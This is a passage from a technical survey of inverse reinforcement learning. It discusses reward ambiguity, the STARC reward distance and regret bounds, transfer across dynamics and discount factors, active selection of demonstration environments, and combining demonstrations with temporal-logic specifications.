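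If the robot is certain to find the best policy and can carry it out, the learned reward only needs to identify that policy. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm may stop at a good but imperfect policy, and its quality depends on how the learned reward ranks imperfect policies. Skalse and colleagues give this as a reason to preserve the full ranking of policies.

Skalse and Abate show that whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the expert behaves. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, every reward in the ambiguity set ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the learner observed the expert. An optimal expert who sometimes takes each of the best actions reveals which policies are optimal, but generally not how the rest compare. The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where knowing the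 better action is enough to rank all policies. If the expert always takes the same one of several equally good actions, the expert's behaviour doesn't even determine the full set of optimal policies.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two rewards either produce the same ranking or they don't, and a learned reward will rarely match the true ranking exactly, so it would be useful to measure how close it comes. The size of the difference between the two rewards is a misleading measure. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 for reaching the same goal differ by 999 but produce the same ranking. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 produce opposite rankings, even though they differ by only 0.002.

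*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", proposes a family of distances that remove these irrelevant differences first. The earlier chain from A to B to C can illustrate the three steps of the calculation. The agent can now also wait at B, for an original reward of 0. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 2 at B, shaping changes the reward for waiting to 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.

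| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 |
| Wait at B | 0 | −0.2 |

**Canonicalise.** The first step replaces all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and successor redistribution with a single representative. One way to do this is to choose any fixed policy, compute its value function V under the reward in question, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

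E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

The advantage of an action a is how much the return changes if the agent takes a once and then goes back to the fixed policy. Suppose that policy always moves towards C. Both moves then have an advantage of 0, because the fixed policy makes them anyway. Under the original reward, V(B) is 1, so waiting at B has an advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Under the shaped reward, waiting earns −0.2 and V(B) is −1, so the advantage is still −0.2 − 0.9 + 1 = −0.1.

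The second step normalises the canonical reward by dividing it by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes differences in scale. Here −0.1 becomes −1, and it would do so even if the original rewards were three times as large.

The last step is to halve the straight-line distance between the two normalised rewards, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The original and shaped rewards are at distance 0, as they should be. A distance of 1 means that the normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they rank all policies in opposite orders.

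The distance is useful because it limits regret. Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the learned one, and J₁(π) the expected return of a policy π under R₁. Suppose someone replaces a policy π₁ with another policy π₂ that is at least as good under the learned reward. The true loss then satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where d is the distance and U is a positive constant. The term in brackets is the gap between the best and worst possible returns. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L: for any two rewards, some replacement that looks acceptable under R₂ loses at least that much under R₁. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

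Both bounds can be explained geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the expected discounted numbers of times it makes each transition. Its expected return is the dot product of this point with the reward, so the reward defines a direction, and policies further along it have higher returns. Canonicalising removes the parts of the reward that are perpendicular to the whole set of points, and normalising leaves only the direction. If the directions of two rewards are at a small angle θ, a step that doesn't go backwards along one can go backwards along the other by at most its length times sin θ, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound holds because the set of points has some width in every remaining direction, so the disagreement between the rewards always affects some pair of policies.

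The constants depend on the environment and on the version of the distance, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% loss. The lower bound also applies to the worst pair of policies, which may not include the best policy. The two rewards in the three-route example are a positive distance apart, yet a robot that finds the best route loses nothing by using the wrong reward. In randomly generated environments, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues found that their distance tracked the regret of optimal policies more closely than earlier reward distances did.

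### When the discount factor or the dynamics change

The reassuring results so far assume that the robot learns and uses the reward in the same environment. But one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to use it elsewhere, and shaping and redistribution are harmless only for a particular discount factor and particular dynamics.

Suppose the learner observes an agent with γ = 0.9 in the chain and gives the learned reward to an agent with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, moving from B to C is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth 0, so the new agent moves to C. Under the shaped reward, moving to C is worth −1. Waiting forever gives −0.2 per step, or −0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.4 in total, so the new agent stays at B. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever under the shaped reward is worth −2, so the observed agent would move to C under either reward.

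At γ = 0.5, the canonical reward for waiting is −0.5 under the original reward and −0.2 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.3 under the shaped one. These become −1 and 1 after normalising, so the reversal is complete and the distance has gone from 0 to its maximum of 1.

A change in the dynamics can also make the remaining ambiguity matter, by shifting probability among successor states. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and the only alternative is a safe action worth 0. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes give an expected reward of 1, and so do rewards of 3 and −1, so the observed agent behaves identically under both pairs. Now suppose the probabilities change to 0.1 for the first outcome and 0.9 for the second. The first pair still gives 1, but the second gives 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the safe action is now best under the second pair but not the first.

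Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are always possible. Their result for dynamics covers every behavioural model in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard ones. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, the ambiguity set contains pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor if shaping leaves behaviour unchanged and the agent's action affects where it goes in at least one state.

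A tiny change in γ or in the outcome probabilities can reverse the choice because the ambiguity set contains rewards of any size. In the chain, a potential of 2 at B reverses the choice only when γ falls below 0.8. A potential of 12 reverses it at 0.89, where waiting has a value of about −10.9 and moving on has a value of −11. If the probabilities of the two outcomes change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51, rewards of 3 and −1 still favour the risky action. Rewards of 61 and −59 have the same expected value as 3 and −1 under the old probabilities, but an expected value of −0.2 under the new ones.

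Skalse and colleagues proved earlier that, for every action whose outcome probabilities change, rewards can be redistributed to produce any expected reward in the new environment. With two outcomes, this means solving two equations, one that preserves the old average and one that sets the new average. For example, rewards of −122.75 and 124.75 make the risky action worth 100 under probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

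The remaining ambiguity matters when someone learns a reward in a simulator and then uses it on a real robot, since the two never have exactly the same dynamics. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right or on one of the two neighbouring diagonals with equal probability. Moving right earns an average of 1 if every landing is worth 1, but also if landing directly to the right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2. If the floor stops being slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

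### What restricting the rewards buys

These theorems describe the worst reward in the ambiguity set, and they allow that reward to be any function of the state, action and next state. A sensible learner might never choose rewards of 61 and −59 when rewards of 1 and 1 also fit the demonstrations. The theorems show that the demonstrations alone don't rule out a bad choice, but they don't show that a bad choice is likely.

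Even when the true reward is sensible, the learner must avoid returning a reward that leads to very different behavior after the change. Skalse and Abate point out that every true reward shares its ambiguity set with such rewards, so the failure occurs whatever the true reward is. A restriction therefore helps only if the true reward satisfies it and the algorithm enforces it. When both conditions hold, the restriction can shrink the ambiguity set but never enlarge it.

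A common restriction lets the reward depend only on the state and action. This rules out redistribution on its own, so the theorem about dynamics no longer applies. But Skalse and Abate note that shaping and redistribution together can still produce a permitted reward, by adding γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, where the average is taken under the old dynamics. When the dynamics change, that average is wrong, and the resulting error can change the agent's choices.

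The error is small if both the change in the dynamics and the potential are small. This helps explain why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a more encouraging result. They assume that rewards depend on the state and action and belong to a bounded class, and that experts follow an entropy-based or similar model. They then give conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers to slightly different dynamics with limited regret, and conditions for transfer to any dynamics when the learner observes experts in at least two sufficiently different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that similar dynamics support local transfer and that observing diverse dynamics supports broad transfer.

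Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a stronger restriction, but how much it helps depends on the environment, as the mug example showed. It does not prevent the reversal with two outcomes. Suppose the risky action is equally likely to lead to state X or state Y, and the rewards belong to those states. Rewards of 1 and 1 still produce the same behaviour as 3 and −1, because no action makes X more likely than Y. The learner therefore cannot tell a person who likes both states equally from one who loves X and dislikes Y. The restriction would resolve this only if the environment also offered an action with different odds of reaching X and Y.

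Known features can be more effective. If the learner knows that the reward in the chain depends only on whether the agent reaches C, the original reward is allowed and the shaped one is not. Adding features for arriving at B, waiting there and leaving it would allow the shaped reward again. The benefit therefore depends on which features the learner leaves out, and leaving out one that the person cares about would exclude the true reward. Skalse and Abate give an extreme case in which the reward is non-zero for only one transition. No two such rewards differ by shaping, so Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors no longer applies.

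A softer option is to treat some rewards as more likely than others. Suppose the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to a set of plausible rewards, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. If the learner always picks from that set when it can, any guarantee that holds for the set holds with at least 95% probability. In the chain, this example set would favour the original reward, which has one non-zero entry, over the shaped one, which has three. The 95% has to come from knowledge of what people tend to want, since the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well.

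## Collecting behaviour that separates the candidates

When several rewards fit the demonstrations, the most direct way to distinguish them is to watch the expert in a situation where they predict different behaviour. In the mug example, the recorded trips determine only the sum of the laptop penalty p and the person bonus b, which is about 3.1. If someone puts the laptop away, the entropy-based model with α = 1 predicts that the demonstrator will go around in 29% of trips if b is 0, 66% if b is 1.55 and 90% if b is 3.1. Twenty trips would almost always be enough to tell a bonus of 0 from a bonus of 3.1.

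### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh study a learner that picks a series of environments and sees how the same optimal agent behaves in each. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square y may give a smaller reward that the agent collects when y is on the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y is rewarding too, and the distances help the experimenter compare its reward with x's.

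In their first result, the learner has complete control over the dynamics. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst one. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability q and to the best state otherwise.

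Suppose the best state has a reward of 10, the worst has −4 and the state in question has 0. With q = 0.5 the gamble is worth 3 per step on average, so the agent takes it. The learner, which isn't given these rewards, can conclude that the state lies less than halfway up the scale from worst to best. With q = 0.75 the gamble is worth −0.5, so the agent stays, and the state must be at least a quarter of the way up. Each choice halves the remaining range, and the learner can run this search for all states at once.

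The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The scale of the reward and any constant added to it remain unknown. The method also can't recognise an agent that is indifferent to everything, because such an agent may behave like any other.

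Nobody can build a kitchen where a mug moves to any chosen place with any chosen probability, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed set of environments. For each environment, their greedy algorithm finds the least informative behaviour it might see, then picks the environment where that behaviour would rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. The algorithm does well without planning ahead because experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never rules out more later than it would have earlier.

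If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the total volume. If ε is 1% of V, the factor ln(V/ε) is about 4.6, so the greedy algorithm needs at most 46 experiments to come that close to what the best strategy achieves in 10. That factor is small in theory, but it matters if each experiment takes several hours of a person's time.

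Amin and Singh tested their greedy algorithm in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method tested had an error of more than 5 in at least one square. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had reduced the largest error to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. A learner that overlooks one of the minor rewards has an error of 1, so the random mazes had provided little information about where those rewards were. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, probably because typical mazes provided no further information.

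### Why two environments can be enough

A noisy expert's behaviour reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert's, so the learner may need fewer environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to recover the reward, including its scale, up to an added constant. This requires the expert to follow the entropy-based model with a known noise level. The learner must also know the expert's full policy in both environments, which must have different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics.

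The explanation is that each environment permits its own potential shaping. If rewards depend on the state and action, every reward that fits the first environment differs from the true one by

u(s) − γ₁E₁[u(s′)]

for some function u of the state, where E₁ is the average over next states in that environment. Every reward that fits the second environment differs from the true one by

v(s) − γ₂E₂[v(s′)]

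for some function v. A reward fits both environments only if these two expressions are equal for every state and action. Constant functions can always satisfy this requirement, so an added constant survives. Other functions usually can't, because there is one equation for every combination of state and action but only two unknowns per state.

For example, in the chain from A to B to C, the agent at B can either move to C, which ends the episode, or wait. Subtracting k from the reward for moving and 0.1k from the reward for waiting doesn't change the behaviour of an expert with γ = 0.9, whatever k is. For an expert with γ = 0.5, the corresponding amounts are k and 0.5k. Only k = 0 leaves both experts' behaviour unchanged, so observing both would expose the misleading shaped reward, which observing only the expert with γ = 0.9 could not do. The reward for moving from A to B would remain unknown,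 because the agent has no choice at A.

Cao and colleagues tried this in a randomly generated environment with 10 states and five actions. Rewards fitted to the policy for γ = 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. When they also fitted to the policy for γ = 0.25, all six random starting points led to the true reward, up to a constant and small numerical errors.

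### Testing a pair of environments

To use this result, the learner has to know whether two environments are different enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a test that needs only the dynamics and discount factors, so an experimenter can run it before collecting any behaviour. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Place I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, and stack the results for all actions into one tall matrix. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

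rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations, and u and v together have 2|S| unknown values. The condition therefore leaves exactly one degree of freedom, which is the added constant.

Take two states, X and Y, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. One expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The matrix is as follows.

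| Action | u(X) | u(Y) | v(X) | v(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in Y | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switch from X | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Switch from Y | −0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

In each row, the part with u must equal the part with v. The "stay" rows give u = 5v in both states. The third row then becomes 5v(X) − 4.5v(Y) = v(X) − 0.5v(Y), so v(X) = v(Y). The only remaining solutions are constant across states, so the rank is 3 and the pair passes.

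Let the states be rain and sun, and let the actions be taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. In one city the weather stays the same from day to day with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.5. The umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so both actions have the same transition matrix, and the rows for one action repeat the rows for the other. The rank is therefore at most 2, and the pair of cities fails the rank condition. People's choices show how much they want an umbrella in each kind of weather, but not whether they prefer sun to rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can resolve this ambiguity if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

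The mug example also fails the test if only the discount factor changes. Suppose a patient demonstrator with γ = 0.9 and an impatient one with γ = 0.5 have the same reward, and the value of delivery, D, is now unknown. The advantage of going around is p + b − 0.09D for the patient demonstrator and p + b − 0.25D for the impatient one. If they go around in 90% and 65% of trips, these advantages are about 2.2 and 0.6, so D is 10 and p + b is 3.1. The second demonstrator lets the learner work out D, but p and b appear only as a sum at every discount factor, so the learner needs a different layout to separate them. Cao and colleagues show that differing discount factors are always enough in one class of problems, where the state responds linearly to the action and the reward is quadratic.

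A pair can also pass the test and still be of little use. In practice the learner has to estimate the dynamics, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues show that the conclusion is safe if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close it is to losing another independent equation, is greater than

ε × √(2|A|) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

where ε is the largest error in any of the transition matrices and |A| is the number of actions. In the example with X and Y, this singular value is about 0.33, so the conclusion tolerates errors of up to 0.18. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the singular value would be 0.0075 and the tolerance only 0.004. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², so the learner would need about 2,000 times as much data on the dynamics. Errors in the estimated policies cause similar trouble.

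The learner often doesn't need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which checks whether an expert in a new environment would reveal anything more about the reward. If not, every reward that fits the old experts also produces an optimal policy in the new environment. They tested this in a 400-state grid world where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The true reward cannot be recovered there because the wind is independent of the agent. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward, although wrong, produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

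They found the same in a model of a firm's investment decisions, where productivity changes independently of what the firm does. The rank was 552, well short of the required 799, but two experts were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with far larger productivity shocks. Also restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment) made it possible to recover the reward exactly.

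### Asking about neglected features

These results assume that the learner knows whole policies. Real demonstrations are few, and someone guiding a robot arm by hand may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a robot that works out which features the demonstrator may have neglected and asks for demonstrations of them. They model the demonstrator as choosing a trajectory τ with probability

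P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour. A person who doesn't care about the laptop and a person who cares but wasn't paying attention therefore produce the same demonstrations.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup's tilt is nearly the same every time but its distance from the laptop ranges widely, the person was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance. Some features naturally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record the typical variance in each case. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best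 explains the observed variances. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork.

The robot can't tell from high variance whether the person was inattentive or indifferent, so it says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that take this into account. When it learns the reward, it gives the named features high values of β in the new demonstrations and low values in the old ones, and does the opposite for the other features. The old demonstrations then count mainly as evidence about what the person was attending to at the time.

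Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated Jaco arm carrying coffee across a table. The four relevant features were the distances to the laptop, the person and the table, and how upright the cup was. Simulated demonstrators gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. The method recovered the reward better than asking about randomly chosen features and came close to a version that was told which features were missing. When two features were neglected, the size of the advantage depended on which two. The simulation was a favourable test because its demonstrators either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, as did those that supplied the reference variances.

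Their user study used a real Franka arm and 12 participants, who each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured the resulting change in true reward, on a normalised scale, for trajectories chosen using the learned reward. The true reward rose by 0.021 when participants were told the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant but only about 4% of the scale.

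Much of the gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special values of β, the score in the naming condition fell by 0.017, about as much as in the others. When the researchers applied those values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation does justify the weighting, since the robot has no reason to assume that people attended to a feature unless it has just asked them to. But the study gives little evidence that the explanation made the demonstrations more informative. It also didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's plan, and two preferred no guidance.

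One reason may be that the request was ambiguous. When asked about the laptop, some participants kept as far away from it as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and came closer than before. In the laptop task, the standard deviation of this feature rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. The robot's detection rule treats such a spread as a sign of neglect, so the robot might ask about the same feature again.

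The study also didn't test the detection rule, since the robot always named the correct feature, or indifference to a feature, since the researchers had told participants that all four mattered. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and collect demonstrations only if it does. For someone who doesn't mind where the laptop is, that would be quicker than demonstrating indifference.

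### Borrowing from related tasks

Sometimes extra demonstrations of a task are hard to get, but recordings of similar tasks already exist. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines a few demonstrations of a new task with many of related ones, and lets the robot practise the new task. The learner looks for what expert behaviour has in common across tasks, because it can't intersect the ambiguity sets of tasks with different rewards.

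A neural network learns to classify whether a state and action belong to expert behaviour for the task shown in a demonstration. It trains on matching and mismatched pairs from all the tasks, with the robot's own attempts as further negative examples. A second network estimates how many steps the robot is from a state that an expert would visit. The reward is the first network's score plus a bonus for getting closer to expert states, calculated as the difference between the second network's estimates for successive states. This bonus is almost a form of potential shaping, so it mainly helps the robot find good behaviour and adds little information about which behaviour is good.

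Across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods for each task. It came first in eight of the nine tasks. Some of the individual results are uncertain. For locking a door, it succeeded in 57.6% of attempts, plus or minus 31.8 points, compared with 52.0% for the runner-up. For stacking blocks, recordings of four tasks worked better than recordings of two, but recordings of eight worked no better than four. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method no longer clearly outperformed standard methods.

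Liu and Zhang measured task success, not whether the learned reward matched the true one. Their results show that related tasks can compensate for thin coverage when the aim is to perform the task, but provide much less evidence that the learned reward captures why the expert behaved as they did, or that it would transfer to different dynamics.

### What the extra behaviour costs

Combining environments works only if the same reward applies in all of them. Suppose the patient and impatient demonstrators both value delivery at 10, but p + b is 3.1 for the patient one and 4.7 for the impatient one. Both then go around in 90% of trips. A learner that assumes they share a reward solves p + b − 0.09D = 2.2 and p + b − 0.25D = 2.2, and wrongly infers that D is 0, meaning that neither demonstrator cares whether the mug arrives. The learner can't detect the mistake from this data, because there are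 values of p + b and D that satisfy both equations exactly. A third demonstrator with another discount factor might make the equations inconsistent and so expose the mistake.

Differences in preferences are a particular problem for methods that vary the discount factor. An experimenter can't easily make someone more patient, so the two discount factors would probably come from different people, who may well want different things. Changing the layout for one person avoids this, but that person may also have different preferences at home and at work, in which case the state has to include whatever causes the difference.

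Both the learner and the expert also need to know the dynamics of every environment. An expert who has just walked into a rearranged room may take a poor route because they haven't noticed a better one, and the learner would treat the detour as a preference. Letting the expert practise first would help, but each environment would then take longer.

The number of environments can understate the demands on people. In Amin and Singh's main experiment, each of the 25 mazes came with a complete policy, which gives the agent's choice at each of 100 squares. Merker and colleagues asked for far less, with three demonstrations of about 16 seconds each per request. Their robot could ask for so little because it already had a short list of features that might matter, without which it would have had to ask about many more possibilities.

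## Adding a temporal-logic specification

People can often state part of a task as a rule, which takes them less time than demonstrating it in many environments. A rule such as "stay off the gravel until you reach the goal" also covers places where nobody has driven. Lennon (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)*, gives a similar reason for combining rules with demonstrations on army ground robots. Demonstrations are unlikely to cover bad terrain, so they don't distinguish terrain the driver likes a little less from dangerous terrain.

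A specification is a task requirement written as a formula in temporal logic. A computer can check whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, or calculate the probability that a policy satisfies it. The methods in this section assume that someone has already written a correct formula.

### Writing a rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. Its basic units are atomic propositions, such as "gravel" and "goal", which are either true or false in each state. Formulas combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and temporal operators.

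| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a ("next") | a is true at the next step |
| a U b ("until") | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a ("always") | a is true now and at every later step |

The rule about gravel becomes

¬gravel U goal

A robot that parks on the road forever breaks this rule, because "until" requires it to reach the goal eventually. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow specifications, uses this standard definition. Djeumou and colleagues give the same formula to a ground robot but say that it doesn't necessarily make the robot reach the goal. That would be true of a different operator, "weak until", which allows the robot to stay parked on the road forever.

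Wen, Papusha and Topcu give two more examples in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*. The first means "reach the goal without running into obstacles", and the second means "grab object 1 first and then grab object 2":

(¬obstacle U goal) ∧ F goal

(¬object2 U object1) ∧ F object1 ∧ F object2

Under the standard definition of "until", the "F goal" in the first formula is redundant but harmless.

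Both formulas belong to the co-safe fragment of LTL. Any trajectory that satisfies a co-safe formula has a finite initial part that guarantees satisfaction, whatever happens later. The formula G ¬gravel is not co-safe, because a robot that has avoided gravel for an hour could still enter it in the next second. Wen, Papusha and Topcu use only co-safe formulas because demonstrations are finite.

### Tasks that need memory

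Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, with a kitchen to the left and an office to the right. It should collect a mug from the kitchen and then go to the office. The robot should turn left the first time it is in the hallway and right the second time, but the state is the same both times because it records only the robot's position.

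No reward on positions can make the robot strictly prefer to visit the kitchen first. If such a reward made this behaviour optimal, turning left and turning right would both be optimal in the hallway. The state is the same on both visits, so both actions would be optimal each time, and going straight to the office without the mug would be optimal too. A noisy expert with such a reward would turn left with the same probability on both visits, which doesn't fit someone who reliably collects the mug first.

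The problem disappears if the state also records whether the robot has visited the kitchen. Wen, Papusha and Topcu point out that IRL methods usually assume the expert's next action depends only on the current state, an assumption that fails when a task has several stages. A specification defines which facts about the past the learner has to remember.

### Building the product model

The product model combines the environment with an automaton that records how much of a specification the agent has fulfilled. For "¬gravel U goal", the automaton needs three memory values: "pending", "done" and "failed". It starts at "pending" and updates each time the robot enters a new state.

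| Current memory | Robot enters the goal | Robot enters gravel | Robot enters anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Done | Failed | Pending |
| Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Now suppose the robot is at a fork with two routes to the goal. The short route takes three moves, and on each of the first two the robot has a 0.1 chance of skidding off a narrow track onto gravel. The safe route takes six moves and never touches gravel.

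Each state of the product model pairs a place with a memory value. The robot starts at (fork, pending). If it takes the short route, it moves to (first track, pending) with probability 0.9 and to (first gravel patch, failed) with probability 0.1. The probabilities come from the environment, and the automaton determines only the memory value that goes with each new place.

On the second move, the robot reaches the second track with probability 0.9 whether or not it skidded on the first. The product model has two states for the second track, (second track, pending) and (second track, failed). They look the same to a camera, but the robot can still satisfy the rule only from the pending state. A reward on the product model can give the two states different values.

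The probability of satisfying the formula is 1 in any "done" state and 0 in any state from which "done" is out of reach. In every other state it is the average over the next states:

y(s, q) = Σ π(a | s, q) Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s′, q′)

Here q is the memory value, q′ is its updated value, and the sums run over actions a and next states s′. Working backwards along the short route gives 1 at (second track, pending), 0.9 at (first track, pending) and 0.81 at the fork. The safe route satisfies the formula with probability 1.

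### Fitting a reward in the product model

Wen, Papusha and Topcu used the product model to infer a reward in 2017. They first translate each demonstration into the product model by running the automaton along it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, and that the expert follows a Boltzmann-type policy, also called a softmax policy. The learner then picks the weights that minimise

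−log P(demonstrations | θ) − μ g(θ)

The first term measures how badly the weights explain the demonstrations. In the second term, g(θ) is the sum of the probabilities of satisfying the formula from each starting state, and the positive number μ sets how much g(θ) counts. Both terms use the same policy, so the formula affects the policy only through the reward weights.

Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations multiplied by exp(μ g(θ)). The second term therefore works like a prior that favours rewards whose noisy policies tend to satisfy the formula. It can change which reward the learner picks, but it doesn't strictly rule any reward out.

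The experiment used a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The robot had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow one, without entering any red cell. The automaton for this task has six states: neither green cell visited, only the first visited, only the second visited, both visited, success, and failure. All the demonstrations started from the same blue cell and completed the task, and none passed through the upper right corner of the grid.

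The learner had five features. One marked the moves that appeared in the demonstrations, one penalised each step, and the others gave the probabilities of making progress, finishing the task and entering a red cell. Wen, Papusha and Topcu compared three versions of the learner:

- Without the specification, the learner gave negative weights to visiting green cells and to avoiding red ones. It copied the demonstrated moves where it could, and did worst in the upper middle of the grid, where there were few demonstrations.
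- With the product model but no satisfaction term, it did much better. The weight for avoiding red cells was still small, and the robot was least likely to succeed from the upper right corner.
- With the satisfaction term as well, and μ at 0.01, the weight for avoiding red cells became almost as large as the weight for copying the demonstrations. The probability of success averaged 0.999 over all starting cells and was at least 0.962 from every one of them.

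These probabilities are calculated from known dynamics, so they hold for every starting cell if the model of the environment is right. But they measure success at the task in the formula, which the third version was trained to achieve. They don't measure whether its reward was closer to what the expert wanted in other respects.

A test with different values of μ gives better evidence about ambiguity. As μ varied, the likelihood of the demonstrations barely changed, but the average probability of satisfying the formula changed a great deal. Many sets of weights therefore explained the demonstrations about equally well but would make the robot behave differently elsewhere, and the specification helped the learner choose among them.

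The learned reward still depended closely on the grid it was trained on. The feature that marks demonstrated moves has no meaning on another map, and a reward defined on the product model can't be used without the automaton. Lennon notes that the learned policy also applies only to that grid. The Army Research Laboratory tried the method in a simulation of Camp Lejeune, which might need a grid of 250 by 250 cells. A robot could learn to prefer road to grass and avoid forbidden areas, but its behaviour was unreliable. Lennon couldn't tell whether the cause was uncertainty about the terrain or a deeper failure of the learning to transfer.

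### Constraining the policy directly

Between 2021 and 2023, Djeumou and colleagues developed another design for robots that can't observe the whole state. They model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent in state s receives an observation z with probability O(z | s) and must choose its actions based on its observations. The expert may see more than the learner and so act on information the learner lacks.

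As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the learner looks for the most random policy that earns the same return as the demonstrations. The policy must also satisfy the formula φ with at least a chosen probability λ. The combined problem is

min over θ, max over σ: H(σ) + R(σ, θ) − R(expert, θ)

subject to P(φ | σ) ≥ λ

Here σ is the learner's policy, H(σ) is its discounted causal entropy, and R(σ, θ) is its expected return under the reward with weights θ. R(expert, θ) is the average return of the demonstrations under the same reward. The solution is a saddle point, a maximum over the policy and a minimum over the weights.

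The algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for the current weights and updating the weights by comparing feature counts, as in maximum-entropy IRL. An earlier version of the work, *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues), derives the weights as the multipliers on the constraint that the feature counts match.

The harder step is finding the policy. Djeumou and colleagues describe a policy by its visitation counts. Let m(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and n(s, a) the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a there. The expected return is then a simple weighted sum of the counts n(s, a), and the entropy is

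H = −Σ n(s, a) log(n(s, a) / m(s))

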